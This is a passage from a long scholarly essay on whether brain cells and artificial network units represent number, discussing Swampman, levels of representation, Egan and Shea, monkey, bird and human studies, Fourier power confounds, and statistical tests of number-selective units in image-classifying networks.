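Philosophers know this objection through Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect physical copy of Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *What really lives in the swamp* describes Swampman weighing up a career as a philosopher and giving thoughtful answers to questions about it. The argument is that he plainly seems to have representations but has no history of selection, so theories that require one must be false. Cao raises the question for models in *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* A number version would be a network whose random weights happen to equal those of the trained number-reporting network, so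 that it reports number perfectly from the start.

Shea's account weakens the objection by counting recent history. As Egan explains, task functions can arise from learning and from contributions to an organism's survival, so Swampman begins to acquire them once he interacts with his surroundings. His internal states still have no content at the instant of his creation, but they begin to acquire it if he steps round four holes and survives as a result. The survival condition applies only to organisms, so the lucky network needs either feedback that preserves its behaviour or a designer who puts it to use. Someone who installed it in a fruit-counting machine would arguably be such a designer.

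Another reply denies that Swampman is a counterexample. Scientific categories are useful when their members are alike for a reason, because we can then expect what we learn about some members to hold for others. Millikan calls such groups real kinds. Working visual systems are alike partly because selection and learning fitted their parts to one another. Swampman resembles them by accident, so a theory of working visual systems need not cover him.

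This reply is more convincing for ordinary random networks than for the perfect copy. Finding a tuned unit in a trained animal gives us some reason to expect that later stages have adjusted to its output, but finding one in a random network does not. The perfect copy, however, does have later stages that use the unit in the right way, so an engineer could predict its answers just as they would predict the trained network's. Someone who uses the concept of representation only to make such predictions has little reason to consider the network's history.

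### Information, usability and use

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort these uses into three levels in *Use and usability*.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This level provides no principled way to identify misrepresentation, and a state may have many contents at once. At Level 2, the information must also be potentially useful for the system's goals and in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, so that the state affects later processing or behaviour. Baker and colleagues recommend choosing the level that suits the research question. They do not regard the higher levels as better or as strictly containing the lower ones.

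Later processing cannot add to the information about number that the retina carries, but it can put that information in a format that is easier to extract. Researchers often test for this with a linear decoder, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of the units' responses. If such a decoder can predict number from a group of tuned units but not from the retina, the units represent number at Level 2 in a way that the retina does not. The test assumes that later brain areas combine responses in roughly this way, and that number is relevant to what the animal is trying to do.

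Baker and colleagues say that studies of neural tuning typically take a Level 1 approach. Adding control sets tells us more about which information the unit carries, but the evidence remains at Level 1. Nieder's statement that tuned cells "represented numerosity" can be read as a Level 1 claim, which his data support to the extent that his controls rule out correlated features. His explanation of the monkeys' wrong choices needs further evidence, because it assumes that the monkey relies on the cells. The weaker firing on error trials fits that assumption, but a lapse of attention could cause both the weaker firing and the wrong choice.

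Level 3 calls for evidence about effects. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, interventions on brain area MT change its decisions, which is a large part of the case that MT represents motion. Stimulus experiments can provide some evidence too. If a frog hunts cardboard shapes as readily as worms, it is probably using features that the two share. Varying the size of the fruit pieces would show whether the fruit-eating animal's choices follow number or amount, but not which of its units are responsible.

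The results for the three networks differ here from those on the four accounts. All three units can represent number at Level 1, and a linear decoder might extract number from all three networks. At Level 3, the unit in the random network may still affect the output, but the output serves no goal. The object-recognition network may use its unit, but not as a sign of number. Showing that a system uses a state therefore does not establish what the state means. Baker and colleagues make this point with the frog. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's midbrain responds to moving dark spots and drives its prey-catching, but it is still an open question whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving objects".

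Researchers seem aware of the gap between what they believe and what they can demonstrate. At a 2024 conference, the collaboration invited visitors to its poster to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some marked a lower level for publishing than for thinking, and nobody marked a higher one. The poll was informal and its respondents were self-selected.

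### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks that the search for the one correct content rests on a mistake. She criticizes Shea's preference for unmediated explanations. Flies make the frog's cells fire, and so do small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. All three dependences are objective, and she argues that none is more direct than the others. The one involving nutritious objects looks best only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. She thinks we choose it because we like simple, transparent explanations, and that a theory of content as something found in nature cannot rely on that preference.

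Egan herself proposes that content is a gloss on the scientific theory, a convenient way of connecting the theory with what we wanted to explain. The theory itself gives the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the process that computes it, and the correlations between internal states and the world under normal conditions. For the corrected Fourier unit, the theory would cover how the unit combines contrast signals, the corrected power at which its response peaks, and the fact that this power usually occurs with four items in ordinary scenes. Someone explaining how the monkey matches displays will find it helpful to say that the unit represents four, while someone studying early vision may prefer to say that it represents power. Egan would not expect any further fact to make either description the right one.

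Shea anticipated part of this objection, arguing that content captures patterns that a list of inputs and movements would miss, since many different inputs can lead through one internal state to the same distant outcome. The cross-format unit, for example, groups dots, sequences and tones that have little in common except number. Egan agrees that the pattern is real, but says we can describe it as a correlation between the unit's firing and four items in all three formats, and that calling the firing a representation of four adds nothing essential. Shea responds that someone who accepts the whole pattern, including its role in success and failure, has accepted what he means by representation, but Egan denies that the dispute is only about the word.

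Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies to Egan by accepting her standards and trying to meet them. Egan requires that a theory use content to distinguish states, and that something other than the scientist's convenience determine the content. Heemskerk's example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in monkeys. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell's response was roughly a weighted sum of these numbers. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others to appearance. Both kinds of cell computed the same type of function, so the researchers distinguished them by what they encoded.

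Heemskerk limits the possible contents by what the system can take in and what its later stages can read out. Suppose a unit fires at 50 impulses per second for four small dots and at 100 for four large ones, but every cell that receives its output responds to any rate above 50 as it does to 50. An experimenter could learn the size of the dots from the unit, but the brain could not, so size is not part of the content. This limit depends on the brain, not on anyone's preferences. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao's claim about what the brain reads from the face cells is still a hypothesis.

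The reply works better against some of Egan's claims than others. She could say that different weights make different functions, and that the link with shape or appearance is one of the correlations she already includes in the theory. But the limit on what later stages can read rules out some contents, and experimenters can test it. It would rule out dot size for the unit just described, even if the experimenter found it convenient to say that the unit represents dot size.

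The way later stages use the Fourier unit's signal would not settle whether the unit represents number or corrected power, because they can use the signal equally well under either description. Heemskerk accepts some indeterminacy as harmless when the competing descriptions pick out the same phenomena. These two nearly do in ordinary scenes, but they differ for an unusual texture that gives five dots the power of four, where the unit's response is an error only if it represents number. If the monkey had learned to match by number, an appeal to the task would settle that case in favour of number, but Egan would reply that we chose to describe the task that way.

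## Number neurons in animal and human brains

Most of what we know about number neurons comes from recordings made with electrodes in the brains of monkeys and birds. In people, researchers mainly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and so reflects the combined activity of large groups of neurons.

### How common the cells are

Nieder reports that in monkeys trained to match displays by number, 20 to 30 per cent of cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, are number-selective. The proportion is 15 to 20 per cent in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), which lies in a fold of the parietal lobe called the intraparietal sulcus. Most of these cells are tuned, meaning that each responds most strongly to a particular number. One prefrontal cell responded most strongly to six in a test that went up to 30, so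 its peak did not simply reflect where the test range ended.

Roitman and colleagues found a much higher share in the nearby lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where the firing of 35 of 57 cells varied with number. Their monkeys did not have to judge number. Dots appeared on one side of the screen for 0.4 seconds, then the monkey earned a drink by looking at a target on the other side. In each block of trials, one number of dots signaled a small drink and all the others signaled a larger one. The cells fired in the same way to a given number whichever drink it signaled, so expected reward does not explain why their firing varied with number.

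Roitman and colleagues may have found a high share of LIP cells whose responses varied with number because they put the dots in each cell's receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to. In an earlier experiment with dots at the centre of gaze, the responses of only 10 of 77 LIP cells varied with number.

Nieder (2025), in *Numerosity coding in the brain*, counts about 30 single-cell studies that found tuned cells, and names the LIP experiment as the only one to report monotonic responses. Wu and colleagues have now reported monotonic responses in pigeons too. They recorded 467 cells in the entopallium, a visual region of the forebrain, and 191 passed their test. Of these, 155 fired more as the number of dots rose from one to five, and 36 fired less. Some responded in steps, with one firing rate for one or two dots and another for three to five. Such a cell cannot represent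 four, though it might represent "three or more".

The table lists these shares beside figures that Wu and colleagues collected for the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the bird brain that many researchers compare to the prefrontal cortex.

| Animal and region | What the animal was doing | Share of cells that varied with number |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey, lateral prefrontal cortex | matching by number | 20–30% |
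| Monkey, VIP | matching by number | 15–20% |
| Monkey, LIP | looking at a target while dots signalled the reward | 61% |
| Pigeon, entopallium | matching by number | 41% |
| Crow, nidopallium caudolaterale | number tasks | 18–24% |
| Crow, same region, no number training | judging colour | about 12% |
| Young chick, same region | watching displays | about 11% |

These percentages depend on the statistical test as well as the brain. Wu and colleagues searched each cell's response for any stretch of at least 300 milliseconds that met their criteria, which gives a cell more chances to pass than a single fixed period would. The LIP figure includes any cell whose firing varied with number, whereas the pigeon figure includes only those that also passed a control.

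Training on number cannot have created the cells in the last two rows. Nieder's 2016 review also reports tuned cells in untrained monkeys, in both VIP and the prefrontal cortex. When the same monkeys later learned to judge number, their prefrontal cells became more responsive and more selective, but their VIP cells did not change. If learning gives a cell its function, as on a theory like Dretske's, the prefrontal cells are more likely than the VIP cells to have acquired the function of indicating number in the task. If the VIP cells have that function, they probably got it from evolution or from the animal's earlier life.

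### One control at a time

Most of the cells in the matching experiments were tested with only one control. In *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, Diester and Nieder (2007) combined a standard set of displays with one control set in each session and changed the control from day to day. Wu and colleagues used the same design 19 years later, so nobody knows how many of their 191 cells would have passed all three controls, for density, total area and perimeter.

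Wu and colleagues chose this design to get enough trials. They averaged 46 correct trials for each number in each set. Showing all four sets in every session would have cut this to about 23, still well above their required minimum of ten. This would have weakened the test of each feature but let them test every cell for every feature.

Wu and colleagues' test of the pigeon cells has a further problem. They checked each result by shuffling the number labels many times and repeating the analysis, which guards against finding an effect of number by chance but not against missing an effect of the control set. A cell could also pass because of its response later in a trial, even if its response depended on total area in the first part.

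Control displays reveal many cells whose responses depend on more than number. In Diester and Nieder's dot task, 17 per cent of prefrontal cells and 27 per cent of cells in the intraparietal sulcus either responded differently to the standard and control displays or showed a different effect of number in each.

Roitman and colleagues came closer to testing every feature in the same cell. For 14 of their LIP cells, they mixed displays that balanced total pixels, dot size and density. Seven of these cells fired more for small numbers and seven for large ones. Neither group showed a significant effect of any of the three features, and adding number to a regression that already contained them improved the fit in both groups (p = 0.01 each time). With so few cells per group, though, a moderate effect could go undetected, and the effect of dot size in the cells that favoured small numbers had a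 p-value of 0.08.

These LIP cells responded to colour. The dots were red, green or blue on a black background, and the cells that favoured small numbers fired more to red and green than to blue. Blue is usually the dimmest of the three on a monitor. If blue was the dimmest here, the blue dots had the least contrast and therefore the least Fourier power, so a cell whose firing fell as power rose should have fired most to blue. This is only weak evidence against a simple dependence on power, because the experimenters did not set out to vary brightness and the cells may have responded to colour itself.

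### Dots, sounds and numerals

The cells most like the cross-format unit are in the prefrontal cortex. The table gives the results of the two monkey experiments that compared very different formats.

| Formats | Region | Cells with matching responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dots shown one by one, and sounds | prefrontal cortex | 11% |
| Dots shown one by one, and sounds | VIP | none |
| Dots shown together, and numerals | prefrontal cortex | 157 of 692 (23%) |
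| Dots shown together, and numerals | intraparietal sulcus | 8 of 437 (2%) |

In VIP, cells that responded to the number of dots lay beside cells that responded to the number of sounds, but no cell did both. Roitman and colleagues cite 12 per cent of VIP cells as responding to the number of simultaneous dots and 22 per cent to the number of sequential dots. Nieder's 2016 review mentions parietal cells selective for number in both formats. Some parietal cells can therefore respond to number in more than one visual format, but few or none of the cells that responded to the number of dots also responded to sounds or numerals.

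In Diester and Nieder's experiment with numerals, two monkeys first learned to match displays of one to four dots. Over several months, they then learned that the numeral 1 went with one dot, 2 with two dots, and so on. On each numeral trial, the monkey saw a numeral, waited a second and judged whether a display of dots matched it. The numerals varied in size, position and font.

In the first stage of the analysis, the firing of 210 prefrontal cells varied with the value of both dots and numerals, without detectably depending on the standard or control set. The second stage tested whether each cell's tuning curves for dots and numerals had the same shape, and 157 cells met this criterion. On average, these cells fired most to one numeral and less to numerals further from it in value. The numerals' shapes don't explain this pattern in any obvious way, since 2 doesn't clearly look more like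 3 than like 4.

A fixed level of Fourier power does not explain these cells, because a numeral is a single item whose contrast is unrelated to its value. But the monkey knew that dots would follow the numeral, so on seeing a 4 it may have imagined the coming dots. A cell that represented the look of four dots, including their contrast, would then respond to the numeral as well. In many of the cells, the responses to numerals and dots matched within 200 milliseconds of the cell starting to fire. That leaves little time for imagery but does not rule it out in a monkey with months of practice. A task in which the monkey matched a numeral to a sequence of sounds would be a better test.

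Evidence is mixed on whether the human brain represents number the same way across formats. *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* cites recordings from surgical patients in which different cells in the medial temporal lobe responded to dots and to numerals. The paper itself reports that maps of the response to dots in the occipitotemporal cortex also respond to numerals. The two results are compatible because an fMRI measurement combines the activity of many cells, so a map can respond to both formats even if no single cell does. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* found that even the maps are separate for sight and hearing, with several visual maps in association cortex and auditory ones in the superior temporal and premotor cortex.

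### Fourier power and early visual cortex

Aggregate Fourier power is the strongest alternative explanation to number for cells that respond only to dots seen together. Paul and colleagues found that, at fixed contrast, it grows as the number of dots raised to an exponent of about 0.47, so doubling the number of dots multiplies it by about 1.4.

Dot size has little effect on the measure because two changes cancel. Enlarging a dot shifts its contrast into coarser patterns that span a narrower range of spatial frequencies, but raises the contrast at each frequency in that range. Moving the dots changes the phase of each pattern (where its peaks and troughs fall), which the measure ignores.

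Phase may also explain why the growth is close to a square root. The patterns from different dots are out of phase and partly cancel. When many waves of equal amplitude combine with random phases, their combined amplitude grows roughly as the square root of their number.

Paul and colleagues scanned people watching displays of one to seven dots, with twenty dots as a baseline, and compared how well number and power predicted the responses. In V1 to V3, the first visual areas of the cortex, the responses rose with both, but power explained slightly more of the variance, by a median of 0.54 percentage points. In later association areas, where the responses were tuned, number explained more, by a median of 1.04 percentage points. Neither difference was significant in the densely grouped displays.

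Such small differences can still be reliable. The analysis used 20 measurements, and the test statistic for V1 to V3 (Z = 3.92) is the largest that 20 pairs can give, so power must have outperformed number in all of them. For the tuned responses, a few measurements went the other way. However, the 20 measurements came from only ten hemispheres in five people, each measured twice, so they are not all independent.

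The differences were bound to be small. The models for V1 to V3 used the logarithms of number and power. If power were exactly proportional to number raised to 0.47, its logarithm would be

log(power) = constant + 0.47 log(number)

and a straight line fitted to one would fit exactly as well as a straight line fitted to the other. The data could separate the two only where power departed from this rule. The result for V1 to V3 is persuasive because the responses followed those small departures consistently. It does not tell us how much the responses would change if number and power differed greatly.

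The result for the tuned areas is less secure because the comparison favours number. An experimenter knows the number of dots exactly, but the calculated power only approximates any similar quantity in the brain. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the visual system does not perform a literal Fourier analysis, and that it probably cannot adjust the range of frequencies to suit the size of the items, as their calculation does. If a brain area followed its own version of power, number might still predict its response better than the calculated version because of errors in the calculation. In V1 to V3, power predicted responses better than number did, despite this disadvantage.

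Wu and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. They also used the logarithms of number and Fourier power, and found that number better predicted the responses of their 191 pigeon cells. They could calculate power only for images where its frequency limit was clear, and they tested only cells that had already qualified as number-selective.

Changing the contrast would be a much stronger test, because it alters power but not number. Paul and colleagues note that changing the contrast of a whole display has no effect on perceived number until the items become hard to see. So if people judge number from power, they must use power corrected for contrast. The displays in the scanner all had the same contrast, so the imaging results cannot distinguish corrected from uncorrected power.

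These results also don't show that V1 contains Fourier units. A V1 cell responds only to a patch of the visual field smaller than the whole display. The fMRI signal adds up the activity of many such cells, and this sum follows the power of the whole display. A single cell could follow that power only if it came later in the visual pathway and added up the responses of many V1 cells. Nieder wrote in a 2025 review that it is still unknown whether any single cell in the visual cortex has a monotonic response to number.

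Tuned cells at later stages of processing are less tied to location. The same review describes a prefrontal cell that responded most to five dots in the centre of the screen, although its receptive field was in the top left corner. Other tuned cells had no measurable receptive field. Such a cell must get its information about the dots from other cells that cover the centre of the screen, but those cells could be supplying either number or corrected power.

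### Larger numbers and more features

Karami, Castaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct neural representational geometries of numerosity in early visual and association regions*, tested larger numbers and controlled several features at once. They scanned 31 adults who saw every combination of four numbers of dots (6, 10, 17 or 29), four average dot sizes and two field areas. They measured how much the patterns of brain activity differed between each pair of displays, then tested how much of that difference could be explained by number beyond the effects of item area, total area, field area and density.

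Number contributed independently of the other features in almost every region, including V1. Its contribution was larger in the parietal cortex and in part of the lower visual pathway, where most of the other features contributed less. Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, likewise found that number's contribution increased in parietal areas, especially when people attended to number.

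Although the result for V1 seems to contradict Paul and colleagues, V1 may have been responding to Fourier power in both experiments. Karami and colleagues did not include power among their features, and it would have risen with number because all their dots were black on the same grey background.

Total area is number times average item area, so the other two features determine number. The analysis can separate number from them only because it uses the size of the logarithmic difference between two displays on each feature and ignores the direction. The contribution it attributes to number therefore depends on the assumption that activity patterns differ in proportion to the size of these differences.

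Karami and colleagues also plotted the displays so that those producing similar activity lay close together. In early visual areas, the four numbers formed a roughly straight line. In parietal areas the line was bent, with the two middle numbers apart from the smallest and largest. Simulated groups of tuned cells also produced a bent line, while groups of monotonic cells produced a straight one, which fits the idea that tuning appears late in the visual pathway. But the simulated bend disappeared when the tuning was as broad as other fMRI experiments have measured. The bend in the parietal data might instead come from the task, since people had to compare numbers and may have classified 6 and 29 as extremes.

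### How contrast could yield number

Number tuning could arise from contrast in a few simple steps. In Dehaene and Changeux's 1993 model, which Paul and colleagues describe, the first stage locates contrast in the image. The second adjusts the signals so that every item contributes equally, the third adds them up, and the fourth combines the totals with different weights to produce tuning.

One way to carry out the second stage is divisive normalisation, where each signal is divided by a measure of nearby activity. Suppose that dot i produces a contrast signal cᵢ that grows with its size. The normalised total is then

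total = Σ cᵢ / (cᵢ + 1)

Two large dots with signals of 50 each total 100 before normalisation, as do four medium dots with signals of 25 each and four unequal dots with signals of 10, 20, 30 and 40. After normalisation, the totals are 1.96, 3.85 and 3.80 respectively, so the two displays of four dots have nearly equal totals, both about twice that of the display of two.

The fourth stage is also simple. Suppose one signal rises with the total up to 4 and then levels off, while another stays at zero until the total passes 4 and then rises. A cell excited by the first signal and inhibited by the second will respond to one to seven dots with about 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, a tuning curve that peaks at four.

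This example assumes that the model has already separated the dots. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* proposes a network of filters that respond to contrast between the centre of a patch and its surroundings. According to Nieder's 2025 review, these filters work at several scales and the units normalise one another's activity. These operations make the network's total activity sensitive to number, but much less sensitive to size and spacing, without any step that picks out objects.

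If the brain works like this, it computes number from contrast, but the final cell need not represent contrast. The visual system computes distance partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes, yet we would normally say the result represents distance. Paul and colleagues make the same distinction and deny that their findings mean people perceive Fourier power instead of number.

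Theories of content disagree about how to describe a cell whose only access to number is through corrected power, so a critic can reply that the choice of description is only a matter of preference. Finding power in V1 does not settle that disagreement, but it shows what kind of display would reveal a difference. For example, scrambling the phases of an image preserves its power but destroys the dots. V1 still responds strongly to such images, while V2 responds poorly. If a tuned cell kept responding to scrambled images as it did to four dots, it would be hard to describe it as representing the number of anything.

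### Activity on mistaken trials

When a monkey makes a mistake, it sees the same dots, with the same area and power, as on a correct trial. The image therefore cannot explain a difference in a cell's response between the two, such as the weaker firing to the preferred number that Nieder reports. In one experiment, a classifier decoded the number a monkey had seen from the cells' firing on correct trials but failed on error trials.

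Diester and Nieder found a similar effect across formats. On correct trials, the cells had similar tuning curves for dots and numerals. When the monkeys made mistakes with numerals, the curves matched much less closely. The researchers could test this in 153 of their 157 cells.

This evidence links the cells to the monkey's judgment, but part of the effect could be a bias from how the preferred number is chosen. If a cell's true firing rate is 20 impulses per second for both three and four dots, chance might still make the averages 19 and 21 in a limited set of correct trials, and the experimenter would then call four the preferred number. In any new trials, including mistaken ones, the average for four would tend to fall towards 20. To remove this bias, the experimenter could choose the preferred number from half of the correct trials and compare the mistaken trials with the other half.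 The match between tuning curves needs the same precaution, because Diester and Nieder selected cells whose curves matched well on correct trials.

Wu and colleagues measured the average absolute difference in firing between correct and mistaken trials. Noise alone would make this measure greater than zero, so it cannot show that firing in pigeons predicts mistakes. They used it only to compare cells whose firing rose with number and cells whose firing fell, and found no significant difference.

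When a monkey misjudges a number, the direction of the change in its cells' firing would be more informative than the size. If the monkey mistakes four dots for five, its cells should respond as they usually do to five, so those tuned to four would fire less and those tuned to five would fire more. A lapse of attention would probably weaken both responses. A classifier's failure on mistaken trials does not distinguish these possibilities, but if the classifier reliably identified the number the monkey chose, that would show that the cells' activity matches the monkey's mistaken judgment.

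Even then, a Fourier unit could produce the same pattern. If the monkey relied on the unit's signal and that signal were noisy, a high reading for four dots would lead the monkey to choose five. Error trials can show that the brain uses a signal to judge number, but the signal may still represent Fourier power.

### Joined dots

An illusion separates perceived number from power more directly. When thin bars join some dots into pairs, people see fewer items than when the same bars lie unattached among the dots. Paul and colleagues calculated the power of displays like these.

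| Change to the display | Perceived number | Fourier power |
|---|---|---|
| Join two dots that had no bar | falls | rises |
| Join two dots with a bar that was lying separately | falls | falls |
| Rotate the bars so that they touch the dots but no longer join them | rises | stays the same |

The second row fits the idea that power explains the illusion, but the first and third rows do not. People also see fewer items when cut-outs in the dots create an illusory line between them. The cut-outs reduce power, but they reduce it just as much when turned so that the illusory line disappears.

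When a bar joins two dots, the illusion may show only that people count connected objects, since the dots and bar arguably make one dumbbell. The perceived number would then be accurate. The illusion with apparent lines is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the image connects the dots.

The timing of brain responses also suggests that the illusion arises after the first stage. Paul and colleagues cite electrical recordings from the scalp in which the earliest visual responses varied with the number of dots, while joining the dots affected only later responses. Early vision may therefore supply a measure that follows power, and a later process may group the items before the brain estimates their number.

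The next step is to test whether the tuned areas follow the perceived number or the physical number of dots. Suppose that joining some of the dots makes a display look one-fifth less numerous, so that five dots look like four. A site that peaks at four separate dots should then peak at five dots when some are joined if it follows perceived number, but still at four if it follows physical number.

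In *Perceptual rather than physical numerosity is encoded*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) compared separate and joined dots in this way. They mapped the preferred numbers of sites in the brains of eight people and concluded that the sites follow perceived number. Sites that preferred larger numbers of separate dots also tended to prefer larger numbers of joined ones. This correlation shows that the maps are stable, but it does not support perceived number over physical number, because it would be just as strong if every preference shifted upward by a fifth or if none shifted. The conclusion depends on the size and direction of the shift in preferred number between separate and joined dots.

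If the shift is as the title implies, it counts against the view that these sites simply follow Fourier power. It also raises the question of whether they represent the number of dots or the number of visual groups. Responding to five joined dots as if to four separate ones would be an error in the first case, but may be correct in the second.

### Adaptation to number

After staring at 400 dots, people judge 100 dots to be about as numerous as 30. Similar after-effects occur with motion and contrast, and researchers usually explain them by a temporary change in the cells that respond to motion or contrast. If people adapt to number itself, the brain presumably has cells that respond to number. The after-effect is also a clear case of error, because people see far fewer dots than the 100 present.

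Critics have long suspected that people adapt to something other than number, and Durgin proposed in 2008 that they adapt to texture density. Nieder's 2025 review describes a 2024 experiment by Bonn and Odic in which participants first looked at striped gratings, which have a spatial frequency but no separate items to count. They then underestimated the number of dots in the next display. Adapting the cells that analyse spatial frequency is therefore enough to alter perceived number, as expected if the brain computes number from their output.

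That experiment does not show that all adaptation to number happens this way. The same review cites evidence that adaptation transfers between sight and hearing, and that tapping a finger quickly makes people see fewer dots while tapping slowly makes them see more. Spatial frequency cannot explain either effect. The after-effect is also stronger when the two displays appear at the same place in the outside world than when they fall on the same part of the retina, which suggests a stage of processing beyond the early visual areas.

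Some psychologists doubt that people adapt to number at all. Sami Yousif, Sam Clarke and Elizabeth Brannon argued in 2024 that people stop noticing items that stay the same from one display to the next. Such items would drop out of the perceived total without any change in the cells that respond to number. This could explain why a crowded display makes the next one look sparser, but not why a display of only a few dots would make the next one look more numerous, as Nieder reports. The dispute therefore depends in large part on whether this upward effect is real. The effects of tapping would also need a separate explanation, such as a change in how people choose their answers.

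Brain imaging has not settled the question. *Psychophysical evidence for the number sense* describes an experiment in which Castaldi and others trained a classifier to tell from fMRI activity how many dots a person was seeing. The classifier worked on activity from the intraparietal sulcus but not from V1. A classifier trained on activity recorded before people adapted to 80 dots failed on activity recorded afterwards, and vice versa. The review concludes that adaptation changes the representation of number in the parietal cortex. The failure shows that the activity patterns changed, but fatigue or a shift of attention could also change them. A more specific test would be whether the classifier trained before adaptation, when given activity from afterwards, consistently chose the smaller number that the person now seemed to see.

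The review attributes the failure in V1 to the displays, which had the same overall contrast energy for every number. That would fit the view that V1 responds to contrast rather than to number itself, but contrast energy differs from the Fourier power that Paul and colleagues calculated, because it squares the contrast of each pattern before adding. For dots on a plain background, energy amounts to total area times the square of the contrast, so aggregate Fourier power can still rise with number when energy is constant.

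Other studies disagree about where number can be decoded. One that Nieder cites decoded it from V2 and possibly V1, but not from the intraparietal sulcus. Nieder also cites experiments in which adaptation suppressed early visual responses and others in which it changed the preferences of tuned areas. A change in early vision could alter tuned responses downstream, so finding adaptation in the parietal cortex does not show that it began there.

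## Number-selective units in artificial networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and show the network as many images as they like. The network also responds the same way to the same image every time, whereas a neuron's firing varies from trial to trial. Researchers turned to networks to learn how number neurons might arise, and the dispute that followed exposed faults in the usual test for number selectivity.

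### The 2019 count

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network on about 1.2 million photographs to classify the main object in each into one of 1,000 categories. It classified 49.9 per cent of new photographs correctly. Its training never involved judging number.

The network was convolutional, which means each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. The outputs of one filter at every position form a map. The last convolutional layer had 768 maps of 7 by 7 units, or 37,632 units.

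The researchers then showed the network images of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 items, in three stimulus sets. In the standard set, all the dots had about the same radius. One control set kept the total area of the dots at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between them roughly constant. The other control set used mixed shapes and kept the outline around the items the same when there were more than four. Each set had seven images for each number, for a total of 336 images.

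To decide which units were number-selective, Nasr and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance, the same kind of test that researchers use on neurons. For each unit, it divides the variation in response across the 336 images into four parts:

- number, or how much the average responses to the 16 numbers differ
- stimulus set, or how much the average responses to the three sets differ
- interaction, or how much the effect of number changes from set to set
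- residual, or how much the response differs among images with the same number and set

The test then compares each of the other parts with the residual:

F = (variation due to the effect / its degrees of freedom) / (residual variation / its degrees of freedom)

Here the degrees of freedom are 15 for number, 2 for set, 30 for the interaction and 288 for the residual. If an effect does not exist, its F should be close to 1, and the p-value is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the observed one. A unit was classed as number-selective if the effect of number was significant at p < 0.01 and neither the effect of set nor the interaction was. 3,601 units (9.6 per cent) met this criterion.

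The test easily excludes the area unit. Its response changes with number in the standard set but not in the constant-area set, so the interaction between number and stimulus set would be very large.

The units that passed had tuning curves much like those of monkey neurons, and the curves were likewise more symmetric on a logarithmic scale. However, about a third of the units peaked at an end of the range (1,110 at one item and 133 at thirty), where a tuned unit is hard to tell from one whose response only rises or only falls with number.

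Nasr and colleagues counted a unit as monotonic only if it passed the selectivity test, peaked at 1 or 30, and had a tuning curve that fitted a straight line with an R² above 0.5. In the last layer, 0.5 per cent of units met this definition. The tuning remained when they set the monotonic units' responses to zero, so they concluded that tuned units do not depend on monotonic ones.

This definition misses many units whose responses only rise or only fall with number. A response inversely proportional to number always falls as number increases, but a straight line fits it with an R² of about 0.46 across these 16 numbers, so the unit would count as tuned to the number one. A unit whose response rises with both number and dot size would fail the selectivity test, so it would not count as monotonic either. Tuned units could still be combining inputs from such units.

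The researchers trained a small additional network to use the selective units' responses to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right for 81 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On incorrect trials, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91 per cent of its level on correct trials.

That drop resembles the weaker firing on monkeys' error trials, but it is less informative. A monkey may judge the same image correctly on one trial and wrongly on the next. The trained network always gives the same answer to the same pair of images, so its mistakes come from different pairs than its correct answers. The pairs it got wrong may have had unusual dot sizes or spacing, which could explain both the weaker response and the mistake.

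### More images and untrained networks

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with 5 to 100 images for each combination of number and set. About 2 per cent of the units passed with 20 images per combination, and none passed with 80. Zhang and Wu concluded that Nasr and colleagues had tested too many units with too few images, and that the object-recognition network had no number sense.

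Zhang and Wu also tested an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. With seven images per combination, 12.8 per cent of its units passed, more than in the trained network, and this share also fell as they added images. They concluded that the method must be faulty, because it found number neurons in a network that had learned nothing.

Other researchers treated the same kind of result as a discovery. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an object-recognition network. This destroys the filters' learned patterns but keeps the same weight values. The researchers still found units tuned to number, and proposed that such tuning could be the basis of the number sense in newborn animals. In the full study, Kim and colleagues (2021)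 traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose responses rise or fall steadily with number, a mechanism that Nasr and colleagues had thought unnecessary.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* describes a later test of the network from the 2019 experiment, before any training. The untrained network also had many number-selective units, but their preferred numbers were mostly near the ends of the range, and their responses varied more than those of the trained network's units. About a third preferred an empty display. A unit would show this preference if it responded less whenever the image contained more of anything, whether or not number affected it. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), Cho, Lee and colleagues again found more selective units in an untrained network (7.7 per cent) than in a trained one (5.7 per cent).

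A random network is sensitive to number because its filters respond to contrast, and adding dots adds contrast. It is harder to determine whether any of its units respond to number in the same way when other features change, and analysis of variance is a poor test of this.

### Why the share fell

Zhang and Wu emphasised that there were far more units (37,632) than images (336). The number of units matters for false positives, because a test at the 0.01 level will find an effect of number by chance in about one unit in a hundred. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that Zhang and Wu had not corrected for this.

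False positives cannot explain the original result, though. Suppose a unit's response has nothing to do with number or stimulus set. If we treat the three tests as independent, the probability that it passes is

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0098

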